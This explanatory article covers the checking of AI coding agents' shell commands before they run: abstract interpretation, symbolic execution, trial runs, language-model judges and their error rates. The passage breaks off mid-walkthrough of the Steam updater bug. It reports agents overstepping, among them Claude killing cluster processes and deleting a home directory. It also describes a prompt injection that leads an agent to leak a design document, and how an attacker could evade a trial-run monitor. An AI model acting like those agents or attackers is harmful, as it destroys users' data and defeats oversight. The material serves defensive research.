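# Can abstract interpretation flag an AI agent's harmful commands before they run?

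## What does it mean to simulate an agent's command before it runs?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands or tool calls and reading the results. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex search a project, edit files, install software and run tests, often on a real machine with the user's permissions. Some of their commands can destroy data in seconds. Simulating a command before it runs means working out what it would do from a description of the machine, and using the answer to decide whether to run it. The most ambitious version uses ideas from abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that runs a program on summaries of values instead of the values themselves. A summary can cover many possible situations, including ones where part of the machine is unknown.

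### The loop, the command and the gate

An AI agent runs in a loop. A program sends the conversation so far to a language model. If the model replies with a tool call, the program carries out the call, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLOWSH* that the shell tool is unlike the other tools. A tool that sends email has one well-defined effect, but the shell tool passes a string of text to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and that one string can load scripts, start other programs and touch many files and servers.

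A shell command such as `rm notes.txt` names a program (`rm`, which deletes) and what it should act on. Before the program starts, the shell replaces variables with their values and wildcards with matching file names. An infrastructure command goes through the same shell but sends a request to a cloud provider or cluster manager to create, change or delete servers, databases or storage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of containers on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Little of that damage would have been visible on the local disk.

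The command gate is the point between an agent proposing a command and running it, where a checker can allow the command, block it or ask a person. For a long time the checker was the user, clicking "approve", and users are poor at it. Anthropic reports that they approve 97% of permission prompts. In its study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own files at stake, so 13.6% may well understate how careful people are when their own files are at risk. Those limitations less easily explain why testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

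### One command, four checkers

Consider a line that an agent might write to clear out a build folder:

```
rm -rf "$DIR"/*
```

The flags tell `rm` to descend into directories and not to ask for confirmation. If the variable `DIR` holds `/home/ana/build`, the shell passes `rm` the contents of that folder. If `DIR` is empty or unset, the path becomes `/*`, and `rm` receives every top-level directory on the machine. (Modern versions of `rm` refuse to delete `/` itself, but by then the shell has already turned `/*` into a list of ordinary directories.)

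*From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in the Linux updater for Steam, the games platform, which contained the line `rm -fr "$STEAMROOT"/*`. An earlier line set `STEAMROOT` from the script's location. When the script's path contained no directory, that step failed and left the variable empty, and the updater deleted everything the user had permission to write. The deletion line was the same on every machine, including those it didn't wipe, so judging it correctly requires knowing the machine's state as well as the command's text.

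A text-pattern rule compares the command with a list of dangerous shapes. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes such a checker, with 170 rules, 42 search patterns and a step that undoes disguises such as `r=rm; $r -rf /`. A rule can flag every recursive deletion whose path begins with a variable, or let them all pass, but given only the line above, it can't tell whether `DIR` is empty. ShellCheck, a popular checker for shell scripts, does warn about the Steam line. Lazarek and colleagues also try it on two attempted repairs that test whether the path resolves to the root directory before deleting. The first deletes only if the path is *not* the root, and the second, which differs by one character, deletes only if it is. ShellCheck neither recognises the first as safe nor identifies what is wrong with the second. Rule-based checkers can go somewhat beyond the text. The one in *CARE* (Liu, Zhang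 and colleagues, 2026) also resolves paths and links against the file system, but it checks each command in isolation.

A language-model judge reads the command in context and assesses it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Its designers removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't sway the judge, and removed tool outputs because attackers plant text there. Such a judge can detect that the agent wrote `DIR=build` a moment earlier, but it can't read a value that came from another program. Anthropic has since started to supply some state directly, such as the status of a code repository before `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted work.

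A simulation over a model of the system makes the state explicit. For the line above it would go roughly like this:

1. Start from an abstract state, a compact description that stands for a whole set of concrete states. (A concrete state is one fully specified condition of the system: every file, variable and remote resource.) Suppose the step that sets `DIR` can fail, so the description reads "`DIR` is `/home/ana/build` or empty".
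2. Apply the shell's rewriting rules to both possibilities. `rm` receives either the contents of the build folder or the top-level directories.
3. Look up the command specification of `rm -rf`, a written account of what the program requires and what it changes. Given a path that exists, the path is gone afterwards.
4. Compare the outcome with a harm condition, the written rule that says what counts as harmful. Here it might be "files outside the build folder disappear".

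Harm occurs in one of the two possible states, so it is a may result, which happens in at least one state the analysis considers possible, rather than a must result, which happens in all of them. The verdict is therefore undecided, and the gate can ask a person or first look up the value of `DIR` and repeat the simulation. If `DIR` is the build folder, the command passes, but if it is empty, harm is certain and the gate blocks the command. Lazarek and colleagues propose an engine that works this way on the Steam script. It follows both the success and the failure of the earlier step and warns about the branch that ends in `rm -fr /*`. It can also distinguish the two repairs, because it carries the outcome of the test forward to the deletion.

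A verdict of "harmless" can be trusted only if the analysis is sound, meaning that it covers every behaviour the real system could show, given its stated assumptions. If `DIR` could also have been `/home/ana` and the description omitted this, the simulation would have approved a command that could delete a home directory. An analysis can easily be sound by treating everything as unknown, but it then returns "undecided" for every deletion. It is harder to stay sound while tracking enough detail to reach a verdict.

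The fourth checker avoids the modelling problem by running the command. A trial run is real execution in a disposable copy, with the changes held back until something has checked them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Caper, which takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network switched off, and records its system calls. Caper shortens the record from a median of 62.5 KB to 0.9 KB and gives this summary to a language model along with the user's request. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot. If `DIR` were empty, the summary would show a mass deletion, and nobody would have needed to write a specification of `rm`. The paper's own example is `make clean && make`, a routine request to rebuild a program. In one workspace it deletes `build/`, and in another it deletes the source code and the project's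 history, because the build files differ.

Kim and colleagues go further, arguing from cases like this that nobody can reliably predict the effects of shell commands up front. They say a safe shell should instead run the command, stage its file changes in a separate layer, and apply its policy to what actually happened. This is a serious argument against simulation for local files, but it has much less force for infrastructure commands, which consist almost entirely of requests to a remote service. A rollback can't undo a request once a server has acted on it. Caper cuts off the network and FLOWSH doesn't send forbidden requests, so a trial run of a command that deletes a cloud database would show the attempt but little about its consequences.

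### Counting the errors

A checker can raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless command, or it can miss a harmful one. Precision is the share of flagged commands that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful commands that the checker flags.

Wu and colleagues provide convenient numbers. They built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly destroys a protected file, and gave each a twin with the same request and the same command but a harmless tool. Converted from their percentages, Caper's results are:

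| | Blocked | Not blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous task (102) | 86 | 16 |
| Safe twin (102) | 1 | 101 |

Precision is 86 out of 87, or 98.9%, and recall is 86 out of 102, or 84.3%. Counting all 16 unblocked dangerous tasks as misses is a little harsh, since only 8 of the 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm. In the other unblocked tasks, the agent presumably never ran the harmful command. Without the summary of effects observed in the trial run, the same model blocked 63 of the 102 harmless twin tasks, compared with one when it had the summary.

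Precision depends heavily on how common harm is. Half the tasks in this test are dangerous, which is nothing like ordinary work. Suppose instead that one command in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 commands, a checker with the same error rates would catch about 84 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 980 harmless ones, so precision would fall from 98.9% to around 8%. (One false alarm in 102 is also thin evidence, and the true rate could be several times higher.)

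For this reason, many sources give the false-positive rate, the share of harmless commands flagged, instead of precision. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases where the agent overstepped. That miss rate corresponds to about nine missed commands and a recall of 83%. Precision can't be calculated from these two rates because they were measured on different sets of commands.

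### Honest mistakes and planted commands

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and take a step the user never authorised. It may make an honest mistake, such as believing a shared resource is a test copy. An attacker may have planted instructions in something the agent read, which is called prompt injection. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it did not see this in practice.

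An empty `DIR` is an honest mistake, and two incidents reported in 2026 look similar. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* blames a "variable collision", and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns directory entries that point to other directories. The damage depended on a variable's value in the first case and a link's target in the second. Simulating a command should add the most over reading its text when the outcome depends on such facts about the machine.

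Commands planted by an attacker can each look like a plausible step in the user's task. In Kim and colleagues' running example, a user asks an agent to compare a confidential project with related work. One of the downloaded papers contains an instruction to install a package called `acme-compare`. Installing the package overwrites a protected directory, and running it sends the project's design document to the attacker.

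The distinction matters for measurement because attackers, unlike mistakes, adapt to the checker. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile program could detect the trial run and do nothing harmful during it, or delay the damage until later, and that neither of their benchmarks includes such an attacker. An attacker facing a simulation would naturally hide the harm in a program that has no specification. A sound analysis would then return "undecided" rather than "harmless", and the user would be asked an extra question. Given how people answer those questions, that may be enough for the attack to succeed.

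### Which parts exist

Command gates that use text rules or language-model judges are in everyday use. Anthropic made its judge the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. Trial runs exist in working research systems, including Caper, FLOWSH and YoloFS. YoloFS, the file system described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), shows the agent a summary of each command's file changes and lets it undo them before the user commits them. *StateMirror* (2026) has a narrower scope. It extracts the assumptions behind a proposed action, such as those about files and the working directory, and checks them against the live machine without changing anything. Because it targets actions that rest on false assumptions, it can miss a harmful command whose assumptions are true.

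As of early December 2026, no published system appears to run a full may-and-must analysis on the commands an agent proposes. *Agents as Software* (2026) recommends something close, an analyser that covers all the states an agent might reach and flags any path to a high-impact action that comes before the required evidence, but as an item on a research agenda. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) applies the mathematics to the evidence that software agents gather. (It also uses "must analysis" in a different sense, for an analysis that reports only behaviours that really can occur.)

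Other projects have built parts of such a check. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies abstract interpretation to the scripts bundled with an agent's "skills", which are packages of instructions and code. The method computes every effect a script could have and compares the result with the permissions the skill declares. The released code does this with pattern-based scanners, and the analysis doesn't cover commands the agent writes while it works. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with the right design for checking commands before they run. It suspends a tool call, projects the next state, and blocks the call if an upper bound on the probability of a policy violation is too high. The paper's tests on terminal agents track whether sensitive files leak, but don't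 cover deletion.

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) comes closest to the kind of verdict abstract interpretation gives, because it lets an action proceed only if it is safe in every "world" consistent with the evidence. In one example, an agent remembers that `/work/run/latest` is disposable, but the path may since have become a link to shared results. The agent can delete it only after a quick, read-only check rules that out. In the paper's simulator, acting on the single most plausible world led to an unsafe action in 41.2% of episodes, compared with 2.6% for SafeCommit, which used about one check every two episodes. But the simulator supplied three to six candidate worlds for each episode and labeled which actions were safe in each. A checker for real shell commands would have to work out both the possible worlds and which actions are safe in them.

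## How can a program reason about values it does not know?

An analyser can handle an unknown value by computing with all the values it might have. Patrick and Radhia Cousot turned this idea into a general method in their 1977 paper *Abstract Interpretation*, which shows how to derive facts about every possible run of a program without running it. A folder and a count of its files are enough to explain most of the mathematics. (A real analyser also needs descriptions of text strings and of whole file trees.)

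### Descriptions that stand for many states

A machine is in exactly one concrete state at a time, but a checker at the command gate usually lacks some of the facts about that state. It therefore has to start from the set P of all concrete states that fit the facts it has. Running a command c from each state in P would give the set post(c, P) of every state the machine could end up in. Checking for harm would be easy with this set, but such sets are far too large to list. If each of forty files may or may not exist, P has 2⁴⁰ members, about a trillion, even ignoring what the files contain.

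An abstract interpreter works with short descriptions instead, which are the abstract states. Suppose all that matters is how many files a folder holds. A common description for a number is a range, such as 3..7. Two functions link descriptions to sets:

- Concretisation, γ, takes a description to the set it stands for: γ(3..7) = {3, 4, 5, 6, 7}.
- Abstraction, α, takes a set to the tightest description that covers it: α({3, 7}) = 3..7.

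Converting a set to a description and back can add values but never removes any, because S ⊆ γ(α(S)) for every set S. For example, {3, 7} comes back as {3, 4, 5, 6, 7}. (The full theory usually requires a slightly stronger condition, that α(S) ⊑ a exactly when S ⊆ γ(a), where ⊑ means "is at least as precise as". Mathematicians call such a pair of functions a Galois connection.) If the checker has no information about the folder, it uses the description 0..∞ and can continue the analysis.

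Each command then needs a transfer function, which turns a description of the state before the command into a description of the state after it. Write c♯ for the transfer function of c. Deleting one file lowers the count by one, so 3..7 becomes 2..6. The transfer function is sound if, for every description a,

post(c, γ(a)) ⊆ γ(c♯(a))

This condition means that the new description must cover every result of running the real command in any state that a stands for. The answer 2..6 passes. The answer 2..5 fails, because a folder with seven files would end up with six. The answer 0..∞ also passes, but it is too vague to be useful. The most precise sound choice is α(post(c, γ(a))), but computing it directly can mean listing the set that the description was supposed to replace, so designers usually write a simpler function by hand and prove that it meets the condition.

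Sound steps add up to sound scripts. If c♯ and d♯ both meet the condition, then running c followed by d gives

post(d, post(c, γ(a))) ⊆ post(d, γ(c♯(a))) ⊆ γ(d♯(c♯(a)))

so a designer can check one command at a time. The downside is that a single wrong transfer function can spoil the result for every script that uses that command.

### Branches and forgotten connections

When the analyser reaches an `if` whose test it can't decide, it follows both branches. In each branch, it first discards the states that could not have led there. It then joins the two results into the tightest description that covers both. If one branch leaves 2..6 files and the other leaves exactly 10, the join is 2..10, which includes 7, 8 and 9 although neither branch can produce them.

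A join can also lose the connection between two variables. In the `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` example, suppose an earlier step either succeeds, setting `DIR` to the build folder and `OK` to yes, or fails, leaving `DIR` empty and setting `OK` to no. If the description lists each variable separately, the join is "`DIR` is the build folder or empty, `OK` is yes or no", which covers four states, two of which never occur. If the script deletes only when `OK` is yes, the deletion is harmless on every machine, but the analyser still flags it because the description includes the impossible state "`DIR` empty, `OK` yes". Keeping the two cases separate avoids this false alarm, but the computation can grow quickly, since thirty such branches in a row can produce 2³⁰ cases, about a billion.

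The precision of an analysis therefore depends heavily on which details it keeps. *ABSINT-AI* (2026) describes a system for analysing JavaScript programs in which a language model makes part of this choice by deciding how to describe each object in memory. When checking whether reading an object's property could hit an undefined or null value, the system produced up to 34% fewer false positives than analyses with fixed descriptions. The model works through a restricted interface and never manipulates the program state directly, so a poor choice reduces precision but doesn't break soundness. This approach looks attractive for a command gate too, although 34% is the best case and JavaScript objects are very different from file systems.

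### Loops

A loop may run any number of times, so the analyser looks for a description that stays true after every pass. For example, a script might start with an empty folder and add one log file per pass while the folder holds fewer than 100. The file count starts at 0. One pass gives 1, and joining that with the starting value gives the range 0..1. The next round of analysis gives 0..2, then 0..3, and so on for a hundred rounds. If the loop instead ran until a server replied, with no limit on the number of files, the analysis would never finish.

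The Cousots' shortcut, widening, compares two successive descriptions and replaces any bound that is still changing with its extreme value. Here the upper bound rose from 0 to 1, so the description becomes 0..∞. The analyser then checks whether another pass adds anything new. The loop's test limits the values to 0..99, the pass turns those into 1..100, and 0..∞ already covers them, so the search stops. The description covers the starting state, and a pass from any state it covers ends in a state it also covers, so by induction it covers every pass.

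Widening overshoots the true range. The loop ends only when the count is at least 100, so the analyser would describe the final count as 100..∞, although it is exactly 100. A follow-up step called narrowing recomputes the pass without the jump. It joins the starting value 0 with 1..100 to get 0..100, and the exit test then leaves only 100. In other programs, narrowing may not recover the exact value.

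### Three verdicts

Let a′ be the description after the command, and let Q = γ(a′) be the set of outcomes that the analysis still considers possible. Let H be the set of outcomes that count as harmful under the harm condition. If Q isn't empty, exactly one of these verdicts applies:

| Verdict | Condition | What the gate can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm ruled out | Q ∩ H = ∅ | Allow |
| Harm in every possible state | Q ⊆ H | Block |
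| Undecided | Some of Q lies in H and some doesn't | Ask a person, or look up a missing fact |

If the analysis is sound, every real outcome lies in Q, so a definite verdict of either kind holds for the real machine. An undecided verdict is weaker evidence, because both outcomes may be possible or one may be an artefact of a join, like "`DIR` empty, `OK` yes".

(Q is empty when no outcome exists, for example because a script never finishes. A script can also delete a folder and then hang, so the analyser should test the harm condition after every step and not only at the end.)

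Harm conditions usually combine several facts, and some of those may be unknown. The logician Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic gives rules for this. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves unknown alone. The tables for "and" and "or" are:

| and | true | unknown | false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **true** | true | unknown | false |
| **unknown** | unknown | unknown | false |
| **false** | false | false | false |

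| or | true | unknown | false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **true** | true | true | true |
| **unknown** | true | unknown | unknown |
| **false** | true | unknown | false |

Suppose the harm condition is "the command deletes the file, and no backup exists". If the command doesn't delete the file, the condition is false, and the checker needs no information about backups. If the command does delete the file and the backup's existence is unknown, the condition is unknown, and the gate can look up whether a backup exists.

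*Parametric Shape Analysis via 3-Valued Logic* (Sagiv, Reps and Wilhelm, 1999) applies this logic to programs that rearrange linked data structures in memory. It uses one three-valued structure to represent many possible memory layouts. A formula that evaluates to true holds in every layout the structure represents, and one that evaluates to false holds in none of them. If the result is unknown, the formula may or may not hold in any given layout. When the formula is a harm condition, these three results are the verdicts in the table above.

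Kleene's tables are less precise than reasoning about the sets themselves. The statement "`D` is a directory or `D` is not a directory" is true in every state, but if the kind of `D` is unknown, both parts are unknown, so the table for "or" gives unknown. An analyser that used only the tables could therefore report "undecided" for a script that deletes the same folder in both branches of an `if`, even though the script is certain to do harm. The analyser would have to work through the two cases separately to reach the definite verdict.

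### Moving three files

Consider an agent that wants to put three files into a folder and writes a loop:

```
for f in a.txt b.txt c.txt; do
  mv "$f" "$D"
done
```

The program `mv` both moves and renames. If `D` names a directory, the file goes into it. If `D` names a plain file, `mv` replaces that file. If nothing has that name yet, the file takes it. Assume that the three files exist with different contents, that `mv` has the permissions it needs and doesn't stop to ask, and that the folder in which `D` would sit exists. Assume also that `D`, if it is a directory, holds no files with the same three names. The losses then add up as follows:

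| `D` at the start | Lost after `a.txt` | Lost after `b.txt` | Lost after `c.txt` | What is left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directory | 0 | 0 | 0 | All three files, inside `D` |
| Plain file | 1 | 2 | 3 | The contents of `c.txt`, under the name `D` |
| Absent | 0 | 1 | 2 | The contents of `c.txt`, under the name `D` |

In the middle row, the first loss is whatever `D` held before. With n files instead of three, the losses are 0, n and n − 1. Every `mv` in the table reports success, so an agent that reads only the exit codes would miss the losses.

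An analyser can track this with two pieces of information, the kind of thing `D` is and the number of files lost so far. The transfer function for one `mv` has three cases:

- If `D` is a directory, nothing changes.
- If `D` is a plain file, the losses go up by one.
- If `D` is absent, it becomes a plain file and the losses stay the same.

The analysis starts with "`D` is a directory, a plain file or absent, and nothing is lost". An analyser that keeps these cases separate reproduces the table and ends with 0, 3 or 2 files lost, respectively. If the harm condition is "at least one file's contents are gone", the verdict is undecided, because losing two or three files meets the condition but losing none does not. An analyser that joins the cases after every pass gets 0..1, then 0..2, then 0..3. The final range includes a loss of exactly one file, which can't happen, but the verdict is the same.

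Harm depends only on whether `D` is a directory. The command `test -d "$D"` checks this and only reads the disk. If `D` is a directory, the losses stay at zero and harm is ruled out. If it isn't, it may be a plain file or absent, but the gate doesn't need to determine which. Even with joins, the losses run 0..1, then 1..2, then 2..3, so harm occurs in every possible state.

What the gate must establish depends on the loop. If the agent had written `for f in *.txt`, the number of files would also be unknown, and establishing that `D` is not a directory would not be enough to show that the loop is harmful. The gate would also have to establish that at least two files match, because with a single file and an absent `D`, the loop is a harmless rename.

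### What happened with Gemini CLI

In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, reported what looked like this failure. On Windows, he had asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, to move a folder's contents into a new folder named `anuraag_xyz project`. The agent ran `mkdir` to create the folder, assumed it had worked, and then ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. Afterwards it couldn't find the files and told Gupta it had lost the data. Gupta, who said he used AI to help analyse the incident and write it up, concluded that `mkdir` had failed and that `move` had given every file the same name, so each overwrote the last. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* still gives this version, in which all but one of the files are gone.

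Gupta later wrote on GitHub that he had found the files in the root of the `C:` drive after a more thorough search, and he apologised for the alarm. A commenter quotes his message in a Hacker News discussion of the write-up, copied on the site frontpage.

The overwriting theory was doubtful anyway. Two commenters say that Windows `move`, when given several files and a destination that isn't a directory, stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another says it creates the directory. These accounts can't both be true of the same version of the command, but neither behaviour overwrites anything. A further commenter points out that overwriting would have left one file named after the missing folder, and the agent's listing showed no such file. In Linux tests posted to the thread, `mv` likewise refused to move several files at once to a missing destination, but it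 moved a single file to one without an error. The three-file loop is dangerous because it runs `mv` on one file at a time.

Nobody in the thread establishes how the files reached the root of the drive. One guess is that `mkdir` worked but `..` led somewhere other than where the agent assumed. If so, a checker needed to determine which folder the commands ran in, and one that checked only whether the destination existed might have missed the problem.

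The mistaken post-mortem was based on a wrong transfer function for `move`, which led to the conclusion that the files were gone. An analyser with the same error in its command specification would have wrongly predicted the same loss. The right specification can also depend on small details. One commenter notes that `move` normally asks before it overwrites a file, but not when it runs from a batch file.

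The same discussion gives some easy ways to make the three-file loop safe. With a slash after the destination, as in `mv "$f" "$D/"`, the command fails unless `D` is a directory. With the option `--no-clobber`, `mv` won't overwrite an existing file. Under the same assumptions, the loop loses nothing with either change, whichever of the three kinds `D` is, so the analyser can rule out harm without looking at the disk.

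A much better match for the overwriting loop appears on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a user reports asking the agent to rename about 883 images. The agent's loop built each new name from `BASH_REMATCH`, a variable where the bash shell stores the parts of a text that match a pattern. The user's Mac ran a different shell, zsh, where the variable was empty. Every image therefore got the same new name, and each `mv` overwrote the previous image. One file of about 50 KB was left and about 882 images were lost, which matches the "absent" row of the table with n = 883.

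This is one user's account, but Cursor accepted it in its reply and suggested ways to recover the data. The missing fact was which shell would run the loop. If an analyser's description allowed "bash or zsh", it would return "undecided". If the description allowed only "zsh" with its default settings, the analyser would find that all the destinations are the same and harm is certain. For next time, Cursor recommends doing a similar check by hand, by printing the full list of `mv` commands without running them and making sure that every destination is different.

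### Two meanings of "must"

The loss of at least two files when `D` isn't a directory is a must result, because it happens in every possible state. Some researchers instead use "must" for proof that at least one run reaches the harm. Godefroid, Nori, Rajamani and Tetali use the word this way in *Compositional May-Must Program Analysis* (2010). Their algorithm alternates between may information, which covers all runs and can prove parts of a program irrelevant, and must information, which comes from automatically generated tests that can reach an actual bug.

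*Incorrectness Logic* (O'Hearn, 2020) presents a logic for proving that particular outcomes of a program can happen. Traditional Hoare logic uses statements of the form `{p} c {q}`, which mean post(c, p) ⊆ q, so q covers every outcome of running c from p and perhaps some that never happen. An incorrectness statement `[p] c [q]` reverses the inclusion, to q ⊆ post(c, p), so every outcome in q can happen, but q may leave others out. The reasoning therefore stays sound when it covers only some of a program's paths, which helps a lot with large programs.

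For the file loop, a Hoare statement might start from "`D` is not a directory" and end with "at least two files are lost". It guarantees a loss on every machine that fits the starting condition. An incorrectness statement could start from "`D` may be anything" and end with the outcomes in which three files are lost. Running the loop in a scratch folder where `D` is a plain file could prove that such a loss is possible. But this is little evidence of what would happen on the user's machine, where `D` may well be a directory.

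The two approaches make opposite errors. *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness* explains that an analysis that covers too many outcomes can raise false alarms but doesn't miss bugs, and that the reverse is true of one that covers too few. A gate meant to stop destructive commands therefore can't approve a command just because a search for harmful runs found none.

Demonstrated executions could still be useful after an undecided verdict. In the `DIR` and `OK` example, no search would find a harmful run, because the state that raised the alarm was only an artefact of the join. For the file loop, a search would find one quickly. The gate could then show the user "if `D` is a plain file, this destroys three files", which is more helpful than a general warning.

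### Why some verdicts have to stay undecided

Better descriptions and complete information about the machine would remove many undecided verdicts, but they can't remove all of them. Suppose somebody wrote a program called `check` that reads any script, always finishes, and prints either "harmless" or "harmful", always correctly. Now consider this script:

```
if test "$(check "$0")" = harmless; then
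  rm -rf ~/work
fi
```

In a script, `$0` stands for the script's own file name, so these lines run the checker on the script itself. If `check` prints "harmless", the script deletes the user's work folder. If it prints "harmful", the script does nothing. Either answer is wrong, so no such checker can exist, even if every file and variable on the machine is known in advance. A checker that can also answer "undecided" avoids this contradiction. When it gives that answer, the script does nothing, and the checker has made no false claim.

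This is a special case of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs do, rather than how their text reads, that some programs have and others lack. It states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property. The best-known result of this kind is Alan Turing's earlier proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. Cousot (2000) gives the same reason for using abstraction: the semantics of a program, a mathematical model of all its possible behaviours, isn't computable, so an analysis has to approximate it.

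A sound analysis that always finishes must therefore sometimes fail to reach a correct definite verdict. It could label every doubtful script harmful instead of "undecided", but some of those labels would be false alarms.

The theorem only rules out a method that works for every program, and most of the commands agents propose look nothing like the script above. The three-file loop always finishes, and once the kind of `D` is known, the analysis gives the exact number of files lost. Rice's theorem becomes a practical problem for a command gate mainly when a command starts something open-ended, such as a build or a Python program that the agent has just written. Even then, if the machine's state is fully known, one can decide whether the program deletes anything in its first minute by running it for a minute in an exact copy of the machine.

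Hidden facts are a different obstacle. If nobody has checked what `D` is, even an analyser with unlimited computing power must return "undecided" for the file loop, because the known facts are consistent with losing either no files or three.

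## How does an analysis follow a shell command step by step?

An analyser can treat facts it cannot see as unknowns and work out what follows from them. SaSh, a 2026 research system, does this for whole shell scripts. It looks for destructive mistakes without running the script or having any facts about the machine. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues describe its design in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* and test it on scripts that went badly wrong, including the Steam updater. SaSh implements the engine that Lazarek and colleagues proposed in 2025.

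Its main technique is symbolic execution, a relative of abstract interpretation. A symbolic executor runs a program with symbols in place of the values it doesn't know. If a script uses a variable that nothing has set, the executor calls the value x and continues. Where the program could go two ways, the executor follows both. For each path, it records a path condition, which is a list of what must be true of the symbols for the program to take that path. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once, then checks whether the path is possible and whether it leads to harm.

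The Steam updater makes a good test because its two important lines are far apart:

```
#!/bin/sh
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
# ... 342 more lines ...
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

`$0` is the name used to start the script, and `${0%/*}` cuts off the last slash and everything after it, so `/opt/steam/update.sh` becomes `/opt/steam`. `cd` enters that directory. If it succeeds, `&&` runs `echo $PWD`, which prints the current directory, and `$( )` captures the printed text. If the name is just `update.sh`, there is no slash to cut, so `cd` fails because `update.sh` is a file, which leaves `STEAMROOT` empty.

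CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files* reports that affected users had apparently moved Steam's directories or started its script with the `--reset` option. One user quoted in bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* lost every file their account owned, including those on a 3 TB external drive used for backups. GamingOnLinux's *steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) points out that the comment above the deletion line reads "Scary!", so the programmers seem to have had some idea of the risk.

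### From text to words

SaSh first parses the script into a syntax tree that shows which commands are inside each `if`, loop or `$( )`. It gives each standard variable, such as `HOME` and `PWD`, a fresh symbol, and starts with an empty record of the file system.

Next, the shell performs expansion, in which it rewrites variables and wildcards, runs the commands inside `$( )`, and splits unquoted text at spaces. The splitting causes many bugs. For example, after `X="my path/"`, the command `rm $X` receives two paths, `my` and `path/`, because `$X` is unquoted.

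There are far too many possible results to list, so SaSh describes each unknown text by three properties: a known beginning (prefix), a known ending (suffix), and a range for the number of fields, which are the separate words the shell may make of it. Some examples:

| Text in the script | Known prefix | Known suffix | Number of fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `"$V"` | none | none | 1 |
| `$V` | none | none | 0 or more |
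| `$1/usr` | none | `/usr` | 1 or more |
| `"/opt/$V/logs"` | `/opt/` | `/logs` | 1 |

Each row is an abstract description, as defined in the previous section, because it stands for a set of texts. The row for `$1/usr` shows why these three properties are useful. If the value of `$1` ends in a space, the shell splits the text just before `/usr`, and a recursive `rm` deletes the system's `/usr` directory. SaSh can detect this from the suffix and the field count alone. Apple's iTunes updater, which wiped users' drives in 2001, contained code like this.

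The descriptions drop everything else. For example, when `$0` is unknown, SaSh doesn't work out what `${0%/*}` leaves of it and assumes the result could be any text. Narsipur's *Statically Analyzing Shell Scripts and Their Effects in Context* makes the same choice in an earlier prototype, because such details are hard for the solver and add little to an analysis of the Steam bug. Some losses matter more. A path that starts with `/opt/` may still lead outside `/opt`, because `V` may contain `..`, which leads up a level.

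### Files and commands

SaSh records the file system as a map from paths to states. Each path is a file, a directory, deleted or unknown, and a mark shows whether the script has read it. The map doesn't include file contents or permissions. SaSh uses the read mark as a rough indication of whether data matters. If a script creates a file and then overwrites it before anything has read it, the script has probably lost data by accident.

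A command specification in SaSh has three parts: what the command needs, what holds if it succeeds and what holds if it fails. The researchers wrote these by hand for a small set of commands, including:

| Command | Needs | After success | After failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `cat p` | `p` is a file | The script has read `p` | No change |
| `rm p` | `p` is a file the script has read | `p` is deleted | No change |
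| `rm -r p` | `p` is a directory, or a file the script has read | `p` is deleted | No change |
| `test a = b` | Nothing | `a` equals `b` | `a` differs from `b` |

SaSh warns about a command only if its analysis shows that the condition in the "needs" column can't be met. It therefore gives no warning for `rm p` if it has no information about the path `p`.

These pieces are enough to catch the file-moving mistake from the previous section. One of the test scripts, from a computing cluster, finds a set of files and passes them to `mv` one at a time with the same destination. After the first move, the destination is either a directory or a file that nothing has read. If it's a file, the next move would overwrite it. SaSh therefore warns that the script loses data if the destination isn't already a directory, which is the same condition as for the three-file loop.

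The map is flat, meaning it doesn't record which paths lie inside which directories. The 2025 proposal gives the example of `rm -r "$1"` followed by `cat "$1/config"`. The second command must fail because the first deletes `config` along with its directory, but a flat map has separate entries for the two paths and nothing that connects them. Narsipur's prototype instead used a graph of directories, which can represent this connection. Lazarek and colleagues chose the flat version because it is simple and fast and still finds real bugs.

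### From a failed cd to /*

SaSh's analysis of the Steam script goes like this:

1. It reaches the assignment to `STEAMROOT`, introduces a symbol x for the value, and enters the `$( )`.
2. It expands `"${0%/*}"` to an unknown text d. The command `cd` needs d to be a directory, and nothing so far settles whether it is.
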